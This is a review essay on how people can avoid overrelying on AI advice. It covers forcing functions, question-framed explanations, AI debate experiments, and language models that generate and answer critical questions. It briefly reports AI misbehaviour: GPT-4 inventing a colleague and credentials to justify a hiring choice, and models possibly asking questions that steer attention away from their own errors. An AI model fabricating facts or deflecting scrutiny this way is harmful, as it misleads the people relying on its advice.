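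Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors also have to catch plausible mistakes. Hospitals have tried teaching doctors about common reasoning errors, and interrupting them as they make a decision with checklists, pauses or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that the interruptions improve diagnosis more than the teaching does. Researchers call these interruptions "cognitive forcing functions", and most of the experiments with AI advice test some version of them.

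### Turning an explanation into a question

An AI system can phrase its reason as a question. It can ask, "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" instead of saying that the patient has the flu because they have a headache. This example comes from Fischer and colleagues' summary of *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023). In that paper's experiment, 204 people judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid, with either no help, ordinary AI explanations, or questions. Those who read questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than either of the other groups.

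According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, which lists 210 participants, the questions also made people more eager to check other sources. That could matter more than the gain in logic, because a reader could answer the question about the headache correctly without finding out whether the patient has a headache.

The AI in this experiment was also always correct, so the result shows that questions can help people think through a sound analysis. The experiment did not test whether questions protect people from a bad one. A model that has made a mistake may also generate a question that draws attention away from the mistake. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, presents the technique as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them on their own users.

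### Making people wait or decide first

Buçinca and colleagues slowed people down without using questions. They showed 199 Americans pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the pictures, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

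Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced one of three obstacles: they had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or make their own choice first.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced an obstacle. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with an obstacle, but people who had no AI found it in 49% of the same pictures. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the obstacles did not significantly change how often people copied a wrong suggestion (26% against 30%).

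Across all the pictures, people found the right ingredient about as often with an obstacle (57%) as without one (56%). Since they did much better with an obstacle when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that they followed about 67% of its right suggestions, down from about 72%. They also became better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones. They were about 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one, up from 1.3, and the gap between the two rejection rates grew from roughly 8 percentage points to 19. But the AI made three right suggestions for every wrong one, so the extra rejections of right suggestions offset nearly all of the benefit.

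One of the obstacles also added half a minute to every decision. People rated the systems with obstacles as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but did not trust or like them significantly less. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an interface may get good ratings because its users trust the AI too much.

The benefit was also uneven on the full task. Among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking, the share of correct decisions when the suggestion was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding the ingredient.

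### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Language models give longer advice than a list of ingredients, and designers have more ways to alter it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 Americans for two difficult LSAT questions and two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers arranged for the LSAT advice to be right half the time. One group read it unaltered, and the others saw one of three changes:

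- **Disclaimer:** a line at the end reminded them to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked the words about which the model was least certain.
- **Withheld answer:** the model argued for its answer without stating it, so readers had to work out which option it meant.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

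| Advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Discrimination | How many times likelier to reject wrong advice than right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 1.9 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 1.3 |
| Withheld answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 1.5 |

Highlighting and withholding the answer significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow good advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' overall measure, the ratio of the first column to the second. None of the changes significantly affected final accuracy.

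Even the best ratio in the table is low. Someone who is 1.9 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice gains from rejecting advice only if the AI is right in fewer than about two-thirds of the cases where they disagree. In practice the limit is lower, because a person who rejects one wrong answer may choose another wrong answer.

Surprisingly, the simplest change worked best. But two questions are limited evidence for a general rule, and people who notice a warning in a ten-minute experiment may stop noticing it after a month. Bo and colleagues raise this problem, comparing it to how people learn to ignore alarms.

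The disclaimer's advantage also disappeared with the jars, where none of the changes improved the overall measure. Withholding the final number mostly made people ignore the advice more often. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as following it, people followed good advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and bad advice 57% instead of 85%. If only a move of more than halfway counts, they did not discriminate between good and bad advice, following each 45% of the time.

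Withholding the number nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their own first attempt. The disclaimer added very little time. Participants found all three altered versions less helpful than the plain advice, and highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they should recheck a decision. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. The shop owner's plan to take only the answers she doubts to a solicitor depends on her doubting the answers that are wrong.

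### Asking what the AI assumed

The prompts closest to critical questions are about an AI's unstated premises. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Buçinca's experiment as making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the three obstacles in that experiment asked people to do this, but Ghosh and colleagues did something similar in their own experiment.

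They had 214 people in Britain and the United States review five pieces of AI-assisted writing, such as an analysis of product reviews and a tidied-up set of council minutes. GPT-4o had produced a plan for each piece and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first look, participants did one of four things before writing their feedback:

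- picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed, from a list or in their own words
- named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed
- answered both prompts
- clicked "Proceed"

The first prompt is like the shop owner noticing that the chatbot had never shown the leak to be a "serious defect". The second is more like asking about consequences.

People who received the assumptions prompt missed planted faults significantly less often than people who received the what-if prompt, but not significantly less often than people who received no prompt. They also wrongly faulted good drafts least often, though that difference could have been due to chance. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

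A regression in the same paper contradicts the raw results in two ways. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. People also did better on the drafts with planted faults, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. Both contradictions would disappear if the regression had swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the prompt helped. The paper does not mention such a mistake, so the most important comparison here, between the assumptions prompt and no prompt, remains unsettled.

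The prompts did not make the work feel significantly more demanding. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, but those who received it missed the most faults. Users' preferences therefore seem to be a poor basis for choosing which questions to ask.

GPT-4o also wrote the lists of possible assumptions. Participants who picked from these lists had less to do than the shop owner, who has to notice a missing premise herself.

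### When the AI asks the questions

Other systems criticise their own suggestions. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up shortlists with help from an AI that also showed them "provocations", short texts that criticised its suggestions and offered alternatives. The provocations prompted several kinds of critical thinking, and their usefulness depended partly on how urgent the task was and whether people could act on the criticism. The researchers left quantitative measurement of the effect to later work. People might also reflect on a suggestion, take longer to decide, and still make the same wrong choice.

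*Engaging with AI* (2025) had people answer reflective questions that an AI had written about its advice. Their view of the system's accuracy did not change significantly, but they rated it as significantly less complex afterwards, the opposite of what Buçinca's participants reported. So questions don't have to annoy people. But if the advice was wrong, users whose opinion of it stayed the same had learned nothing useful, and ratings alone cannot show whether they should have changed their minds.

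A chatbot that repeatedly asks people for decisions can do harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomized trial of a chatbot that guided people through personal reflection and was instructed to get a decision from them at each step. The more often it demanded decisions, the more doubt people reported afterwards, and repeated demands produced weaker commitments. Another group answered the same decision questions in a written journal without that harm. The paper attributes the difference to people responding socially to a chatbot, which waits, follows up and asks again.

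The finding may not carry over to AI advice, because the participants were thinking about their own lives and the link between demands and doubt is a correlation. A second finding probably does carry over, which is that the chatbot almost never asked gently challenging questions, even though its instructions also told it to. Anyone testing a Socratic assistant therefore needs to read the transcripts to see whether it asked any before concluding that questions do or don't work.

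### The taxonomy for "reflection machines"

Fischer and colleagues want to build questions into the decision-support systems that doctors and teachers already use. Their "reflection machine" would be an extra component that looks at the case and the system's recommendation, then asks the user about them. To decide what it should ask, Fischer and colleagues combined a classroom list of Socratic questions with a bank of questions that users commonly ask about AI systems. The result has ten types. The examples below are for a doctor, adapted from the paper's descriptions:

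| Type of question | What a doctor might ask |
|---|---|
| Case information | When was the earlier spinal operation, and where on the spine? |
| Relevance of data | Does the factor that weighed most in the recommendation matter for this patient? |
| Dataset | Did the system learn mostly from men, when this patient is a woman? |
| Causal structure | Does this diagnosis follow from that symptom? |
| Alternatives | Would a treatment without surgery do? |
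| The doctor's assumptions | What am I taking for granted because today's other patients looked similar? |
| Stakeholder preferences | Does the patient want to avoid a long hospital stay? |
| Consequences | What could go wrong, and how could we limit it? |
| Change intervention | Would giving up smoking first make surgery more likely to succeed? |
| Model behaviour | The system changes its advice at age 50. Should it matter that this patient is 48? |

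The list overlaps little with Walton's six questions. The dataset question is a version of his field question, and the first two types are about evidence. Nothing in the list covers whether the system is biased towards pleasing its user or whether another source agrees. Much of the list is about the decision itself, including what the patient wants, which no question about an expert's credibility would bring up. Unlike Walton's questions, the list also prompts doctors to examine their own assumptions.

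Fischer and colleagues have not yet tested whether these questions improve decisions. They are optimistic because studies of Socratic teaching, many of them in nursing and other health courses, have found gains in critical thinking. They argue that a test should measure accuracy and also whether people considered alternatives and how confident they were, and they suggest developing a questionnaire for this. Using a questionnaire as the main measure would be risky, because liking and confidence were poor guides to performance in the experiments above.

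They accept that questions will interrupt work and take effort, which they see as an unavoidable part of reflection. The surgeon and the researcher they consulted said that questions should help and not irritate. The paper also warns that a leading question can steer a doctor towards a bad decision, and advises against letting language models write the questions, because the questions could be irrelevant or unreliable.

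### Debate before a human judge

A reader who cannot think of a good objection could ask another AI system for one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, which would give the side with the true answer an advantage.

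Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research on debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the first experiments, short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues then found in 2023 that debate did better than "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges too, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

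In both of those studies, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Someone reading a chatbot's answer does not usually face this gap in knowledge when all the sources are public. Later work found that when debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Another study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

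Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people, without using a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. One pair was that US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight, or that it only funded exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

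Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Using the same model for both sides answers part of Levy's objection to judging experts by their debates, since neither side was the more skilled debater. The debates take time to read, though, at up to 600 words for a single yes-or-no question.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on the statement they were judging, a statistically significant increase. It changed little in the consultancy condition, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may just be a return towards that level. The final gap between the groups was about 9 points, and the percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as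 the cause of a gap that size.

Three other groups that read debates scored between 54% and 63% afterwards, which makes it more likely that debate helped. Still, around four in ten judgements were wrong after a debate between two copies of a very capable model.

The consultancy result suggests that questions alone may not be enough, since that condition included questioning the adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) is slightly more encouraging. Its participants discussed questions with a language model and moved towards the model's initial guess less often when it was wrong than when it was right. In 72 cases they answered correctly although the model's guess had been wrong, and some did so by asking questions that drew out useful information. It also helped that their accuracy was slightly better than chance before the discussion, and that the model sometimes argued for the right answer despite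 its wrong guess.

People's confidence helped predict whether they were right after a debate, but not after the LSAT advice. Carro and colleagues pooled people who read debates on the statement they were judging with people who also discussed those debates. The pooled group got 61.3% of its judgements right. Among judgements made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but these were only 27.6% of the total. An organisation could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to a specialist, though one in four of the confident ones would still be wrong.

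Combining several people's verdicts also helped. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Another language model is not a dependable substitute for human judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

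### Debate on contested claims

Many people hold strong views on vaccines and climate change, and may dismiss whichever debater disagrees with them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using human judges with differing prior beliefs. The researchers started with a collection of claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and selected 121 whose false versions were plausible and whose truth did not depend much on the date. They concluded that debate helps people assess such claims.

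Because every claim in that collection has a known answer, the study could count errors on both sides of a public argument. But this limits the result to debates between a true statement and a false one. A dispute over how long schools should have stayed closed depends partly on what people value, and may have no correct side for the judge to find.

A debate also includes a skilled argument for the false side. If the shop owner's first answer was right and she asked a chatbot for the best case against it, she would get a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The gains in Carro's experiment are averages, so some people may have given up a correct answer because of the debate.

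### Walton's questions and AI answers

No published trial appears to have given people Walton's critical questions and measured whether they became better at judging AI answers. The closest experiments test something else. Danry's questions are about one inference in advice that is always correct, Ghosh's are about assumptions in a plan, and judges in a consultancy ask whatever they like.

Walton's list may not work as well as the best of these prompts. Most of the prompts are about material on the screen, but to answer several of Walton's questions, people have to look elsewhere, at a track record or a second source. That takes longer, and participants in the LSAT and jar experiments couldn't have done it because the researchers asked them not to consult anything outside the study. A fair trial would have to give participants access to a browser and record how long they used it.

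A test of critical questions would also have to separate their effect from the effect of the pause they cause. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on AI writing suggestions, shows how. One group of 65 students had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions and write a short reason for each decision. Another 65 made the same eight decisions without giving reasons, so any difference between these two groups comes from writing the reasons and not from having to decide on one suggestion at a time. A third group of 66 worked with all the suggestions as a batch, as most commercial tools allow.

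An equivalent comparison for Walton's questions would have one group answer them and another spend the same time rereading the AI's answer without the questions. The share of wrong AI answers should also be realistic, unlike in Bo's LSAT task, where half the advice was wrong.

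## Language models that write critical questions

Few people know Walton's lists of critical questions, so a trial would have to give participants the questions. Someone would also have to adapt each question to the argument. For example, "Would some other event account for the sign?" helps a hiker who finds bear tracks only once it becomes "Could a trickster have made these tracks?" Researchers have therefore tried having language models write the questions.

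*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) defined the task. A system receives an argumentative text, such as a debate speech, and returns questions that expose what the text takes for granted. It doesn't have to answer them, so in principle it can work from the text alone. A model that writes counterarguments, by contrast, needs up-to-date facts and may invent some.

### Filling in templates or prompting freely

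Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried two methods on 21 passages from American election debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. Earlier researchers had labelled the argumentation schemes in these passages.

For the template method, annotators filled in the blanks in Walton's questions by hand. In one passage, Donald Trump said that people were pouring into the country and that Americans were losing their jobs. This is an argument from cause to effect, so one of the filled-in questions was how reliably an influx of people causes Americans to lose their jobs. The method produced 129 questions about 51 arguments, but people had to correct 39% of the questions, mostly for grammar.

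For the other method, the researchers asked two open models from 2023, Llama 2 and Zephyr, to list critical questions about each passage. The models wrote 495 questions, and 187 were not relevant. Some of these would have suited any text ("What assumptions is the argument making?"), some introduced ideas that the speaker hadn't mentioned, and others attacked claims that the speaker didn't hold. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt made the results worse, partly because the models wrote more generic questions.

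The annotators then checked whether an answer to each remaining question could make the argument less acceptable. Only 137 questions passed, or 28% of the original 495. This is a low estimate, because another 117 relevant questions matched none of the labelled arguments and nobody checked whether they were valid.

The two methods produced different kinds of questions:

| What the question is about | Template questions | Valid model questions |
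|---|---|---|
| The link between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| The source | 11% | 3% |
| Definitions of terms | 0% | 16% |

None of the template questions were about what a term meant, but the shop owner mainly needs to know what "serious defect" means. Few of the models' questions were about exceptions or the source, although most of Walton's expert-opinion questions are about the source. Only a quarter of the valid model questions duplicated a template question, and the model questions covered at most 52 of the 129 template questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri concluded that a good collection needs both methods.

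### A benchmark of 4,976 questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, used both methods to build a larger collection. It has 4,976 questions about 220 texts, including online discussions of airline policy. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

- **Useful (61%):** The answer could challenge an argument in the text.
- **Unhelpful (23%):** The question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge any of the arguments.
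- **Invalid (16%):** The question can't challenge any of the arguments, for example because it is off the topic, too general or based on a misreading.

Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) illustrate the labels in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* with a text in which a speaker says that a form of capitalism wasn't producing large enough surpluses, so money didn't flow into industry. One useful question is whether something else could explain why the money went elsewhere, since another explanation would weaken the speaker's argument. The question of whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid because the answer doesn't affect how strong the argument is.

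Useful questions are harder to tell from unhelpful ones. For example, asking what counts as "sufficient surpluses" was useful, but asking what counts as "the developed world" was unhelpful. When two annotators labelled the same trial questions, their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because even experts following the same guidelines often disagree, a system is unlikely to score 100%.

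Labelling by hand is slow, so Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested ways to automate it. They first gave models the guidelines and asked them to label new questions directly. The models' agreement with human labellers never exceeded 0.1, barely better than chance.

The scoring program did better when it looked for a labelled question that asks for the same information as the new one and copied its label. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the matching, its agreement with people who did the same task was 0.57. But about a third of new questions had no match, and agreement was only 0.28 with people who also labelled those. Adding 1,326 hand-labelled questions to the collection raised agreement to 0.41, and a simpler measure of text similarity reached 0.48.

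The researchers then had 11 models write three questions about each of 34 test texts. Averaged over three ways of matching, the share of useful questions ranged from 42% for a small DeepSeek model to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger model in each family scored only 3 to 10 points higher than the smaller one. These scores are probably too low, because a question without a match counted as a failure.

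Some models also produced repetitive questions. Half the questions from the two Qwen models fitted one of two patterns, and many from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about what evidence supported a claim. Claude did better because its questions targeted well-chosen claims. Readers can easily remember to ask for evidence, so a model is most helpful for identifying which claim needs it.

### The 2025 shared task

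A shared task is a research competition in which every team works on the same data. Thirteen teams entered this one, and their systems wrote three questions for each of the 34 test texts. The organisers scored the questions by matching, then labelled by hand the unmatched questions in each team's best entry.

Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) describe the winning system in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. It works in two steps:

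1. A "Questioner" model writes eight questions about the text. For four of them, its prompt includes the text's argumentation schemes and their template questions.
2. A "Judge" model, told to be strict and sceptical, picks the best three. The prompt tells it that if several candidates ask the same thing, the point must be important and it should keep the most relevant version.

The winning entry scored 67.6%, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. *COGNAC at CQs-Gen 2025* (Islam, Erana and Finlayson, 2025), by the team that came second, lists 69 useful questions out of 102 for the winner and 64 for the runner-up. That gap could easily be due to chance.

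In the abstract of its paper, the winning team credits two small open models, but the winning entry used GPT-4o in both roles. On automatic scoring alone, that entry scored 50.0% and the version with small models 36.3%. The runner-up scored 61.8% and would have won without the hand labelling. Automatic scoring by matching therefore penalises a system whose good questions are new.

Choosing among the questions was harder than writing them. In a test with small models, 55.9% of the chosen questions were useful when Favero and colleagues picked three of the eight at random, and 59.3% when the Judge picked them. Using the correct labels to pick raised this to 93.5%, so the eight candidates nearly always included three useful questions, but the Judge often missed them. Showing a reader all eight would avoid this problem, but the reader would then have to choose, and probably knows less about the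 subject than the model.

### Whether supplying the schemes helped

Supplying the schemes had mixed effects. In another test by the winning team, 57.7% of the selected questions were useful without schemes and 56.5% with them. The figure rose to 62.4% when the Judge could choose from both sets, though this also gave it more options. The team also found that relying on schemes made the questions less varied.

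According to Calvo Figueras and colleagues, three of the top four teams reported that schemes improved their systems. One of the three was the runner-up, but its second-place entry didn't use scheme descriptions. Islam and colleagues report that adding descriptions to that entry lowered its score on the practice texts slightly, from 83% to 81%, but raised the score of a different version from 79% to 82%. Schemes seem to help a little at best, and to work better alongside free prompting than instead of it.

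The errors on the hardest texts were more basic. In one text, the debate moderator Lester Holt accused Trump of lying for years, and many systems wrote questions that Holt might have asked Trump. In another, Hillary Clinton discussed an agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. A model that asks questions can still invent facts, because a question can contain a false premise.

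### Using answered questions to flag misinformation

In *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025) built a system that also answers the questions. They wanted it to explain why an argument looked suspect instead of only labelling the argument a fallacy.

They began by having an OpenAI model write 4,000 arguments, one for and one against each of 100 topics in each of 20 schemes. Experts kept the 3,566 that fitted the requested scheme, topic and side. For 1,794 of these, the experts then answered a total of 4,687 critical questions, reworded as yes-or-no questions. Agreement between annotators was 0.42, so even experts often gave different answers to the same critical question.

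The system identifies an argument's scheme, then looks up that scheme's critical questions and answers them. A bad answer marks the argument as potential misinformation, and the question shows the reader why.

In one example, someone argues that gun owners should pass a background check and have training because drivers need a licence. The system classes this as an argument from analogy and generates a question about whether the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison. The answer is yes, so the argument is flagged.

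"Misinformation" is too strong a word for this. Owning a gun does differ from driving a car, but that difference is an undercutter, which weakens the analogy without showing that background checks are a bad idea. Almost any analogy would fail if one relevant difference were enough to defeat it. A reader would do better to consider the question and ignore the flag.

The system was also poor at identifying schemes in real speech. On a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, its classifier scored 99.2 out of 100 for the model-written arguments but only 1.0 for arguments from broadcast debates. Speakers leave premises unstated, so their arguments lack the clear structure the classifier had learned. Merging the 20 schemes into eight groups and training on some real arguments raised the score to 44.8.

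A small model trained on the experts' answers scored 73.9 at answering the questions when it was also given the evidence the experts had collected. GPT-4, without this training, scored about 63. GPT-4 answered yes to 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was no, which Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence interpret as a tendency to accept most arguments as valid.

That interpretation fits questions such as "Is the source honest?", where a yes supports the argument, but not the question about differences between guns and cars, where a yes counts against it. A model that says yes too often would therefore accept some bad arguments and reject some good ones, and the overall figure doesn't show which mistake was more common.

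### Work with newer models

The models in these tests are now old, and there appear to be no published results on the benchmark for the best models of late 2026. The 46-task argumentation benchmark by Ajjour and colleagues doesn't include writing critical questions. In September 2026, Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues still called it "a largely unexplored task" in *CRITICS*. They plan to generate critical questions for science students in Basque, French, German and Lithuanian, whereas the existing collection is only in English.

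Current models probably write better questions than GPT-4o did, but automatic scoring might not show it. Two open reasoning models in the shared task produced an unusually large number of questions that matched nothing in the collection, and some of those may have been good. Testing newer models fairly would require people to label their questions.

Developers have built writing tools without such scores. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool built on GPT-5.6 that may only ask students questions about their essays. Its instructions forbid rewriting the text, calling it "weak" or "unclear", or asking yes-or-no questions. Many of Walton's questions are yes-or-no questions, so a tool with this rule would have to reword them.

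*Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reused the winning design in a classroom chatbot called MAIKE. It writes eight questions about a student's essay, and a Judge selects one to start the conversation. In a trial with 65 secondary-school students, some used MAIKE and others a general chatbot built on the same language model. MAIKE's users spent more of their dialogue discussing ideas (56% against 44%), but only about 40% of students across both groups improved their essay scores. Students who carried ideas from the conversation into their revisions tended to gain more, though the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory because the groups were small.

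MAIKE's Judge favors questions that students can answer without outside research. That suits an essay exercise, but it would be a bad rule for checking an AI answer. The shop owner's best checks include looking up *Marsh v Delaney*, and a Judge applying this rule might discard the question that would prompt her to do so.

### Useful questions and better decisions

The annotators labeled a question "useful" if it could undermine the argument, whether or not the argument was sound. People can ask useful questions about correct answers too, so a system could score 100% without helping readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

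A better benchmark for this purpose would use AI explanations of answers known to be right or wrong, and measure whether the questions led readers to reject more of the wrong answers than the right ones. Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave the effect on people to future work, and the experiments on human judgement used other kinds of questions.

A model may also fail to question mistakes it would make itself. For example, a chatbot that has confused the law on homes with the law on shops may not ask which Act applies. None of these studies tested this directly, but one of Calvo Figueras and Agerri's examples shows how a misunderstanding can survive a second model's check. Trump had called the mainstream media the "best person" in his opponent's campaign. A model took "best person" to mean a member of her staff and asked how the media had influenced that person. The model judging the question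 made the same mistake and rated the question useful.

Using a different company's model to write the questions should help somewhat, though models share many errors. Walton's templates are another safeguard because they include the field question even if the model detects no problem. The shop owner could paste all six questions into her prompt, have the model fill in the details of her lease, and look for the answers herself.

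## Language models that answer critical questions

The shop owner could save herself the search by having the chatbot answer the six questions too. Some researchers have used critical questions this way to improve a model's answer before anyone sees it, and others to test whether a model can defend an answer it has already given.

### Checking a plan before answering

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, wanted models to catch their own mistakes in logic and mathematics. They wrote eight questions based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument, which include data, a claim and a "warrant" that connects them. Unlike Walton's questions, these are the same for every argument. One asks whether the logical connections are valid, and another whether the conclusion is plausible. The method has four steps:

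1. The model sets out its reasoning as premises and conclusions, without giving a final answer.
2. It answers the eight questions about this plan.
3. If at least seven answers are positive, it continues. Otherwise it writes a new plan. After five attempts the pass mark drops to five, and after ten the model continues regardless.
4. It writes its final answer, following the plan strictly.

Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions. GPT-4o marked the answers out of 10. These averages across the five models come from the paper's scores:

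| Method | Reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 8.03 | 9.04 |
| Question plus "Let's think step by step" | 8.04 | 9.10 |
| Eight critical questions | 8.40 | 9.55 |

GPT-4o therefore graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. This self-grading probably didn't cause the improvement, since GPT-4o improved the least of the five models compared with its plain answers.

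It is less clear that the questions themselves helped. Two of the models were also tested on a version without questions, in which they wrote a plan and followed it. That alone produced a little under half of their improvement. The rest averaged a quarter of a point, equivalent to one answer in a set of 20 rising from 5 to 10. The full method also allowed up to ten plans, while the shorter version allowed only one, so the extra attempts may have helped as much as the questions did.

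Castagna and colleagues saw the method produce only answers that the model would sometimes have given without it. The critical questions seemed to help the model choose among answers it could already produce.

### GPT-4 and the invented colleague

In *The Fallacy of Explainable Generative AI*, a pilot study from the same year, Musi and Palmieri used questions that depend on the type of argument. They had GPT-4 choose a data scientist for a technology company and an applicant for a £15,000 loan, and justify each choice by analogy, by cause and effect, or by a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

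Three of their four prompts gave GPT-4 the candidates' names and no other information about them, so the sensible response was to decline. GPT-4 ran each prompt 30 times for each job:

- **Step by step:** When the prompt only told it to think step by step, GPT-4 declined in 74% of the hiring runs and 43% of the loan runs.
- **With a critical question:** The next prompt added a question for each type of argument, such as whether the situations in an analogy are really alike. GPT-4 declined every time for the loan and all but once for the job.
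- **Three arguments, each with a question:** The last prompt told GPT-4 to write one argument of each type, question all three and keep those that passed. It never declined.

Musi and Palmieri give an example from the last prompt in the slides for a later talk. GPT-4 chose Giovanni Ferrari because he had a doctorate in data science and had published research, like Laura, a successful member of the team. When it then answered the question of whether the two cases were really alike, it said yes because their qualifications were very similar.

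GPT-4 had invented Laura, her qualifications and Ferrari's, so they unsurprisingly matched. The question tests the inference from one case to another, but it can't expose a false premise when the model answering it also made up the facts.

The wording of the questions also affected which arguments GPT-4 accepted. For arguments from cause and effect, it had to say whether the effect had only one cause. Almost no effect does, and GPT-4 rejected 97% of its causal arguments about the loan. Most of the justifications it kept were analogies.

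Musi and Palmieri conclude that the last prompt produced the soundest explanations, but their counts don't show this. They report hallucinations such as mislabelled reasoning at a rate of 6% with the last prompt and 3% with the step-by-step one, excluding invented facts, which they tagged separately. The samples are too small for that difference to mean much.

The increase in refusals with the second of these prompts is more promising. However, it did not occur with GPT-4o-mini, a newer but smaller model, which always made a choice with or without critical questions in the prompt.

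### Whether newer models still gain

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on the leading models of 2026. Castagna's mathematics test would be little use for this, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 9.8 out of 10 on it.

Newer models also reason without prompting, which makes the original comparison hard to repeat. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models not to show their working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models. The gain from step-by-step prompting therefore depends on what counts as a direct answer. For the most accurate of 36 models, the gain was 2.7 points over the direct answers the model gave when asked, and 16.0 points over direct answers that the researchers forced.

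*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested revision by showing models their own first answers and letting them keep or change each one. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the accuracy of the five main models changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. People who did the same task improved from 83% to 88%. All five models got worse when the task was to work out a film's rating from a review. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 followed the same general pattern.

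That experiment used a general request to reflect, and specific questions might do better. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that an explicit self-critique step usually helped, especially with weaker models. On one set of competition problems, the step raised a very small model's score from 27.5% to 32.5% and a larger model's from 65.0% to 67.5%.

A model can find an arithmetic mistake by working through the problem again, but critical questions cannot supply a fact it lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes this limit and adds that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the author. Questioning may lead the shop owner's chatbot to correct the date if it has miscounted the 60 days. But the chatbot can answer all six questions without having any information about a lease amendment that she never uploaded.

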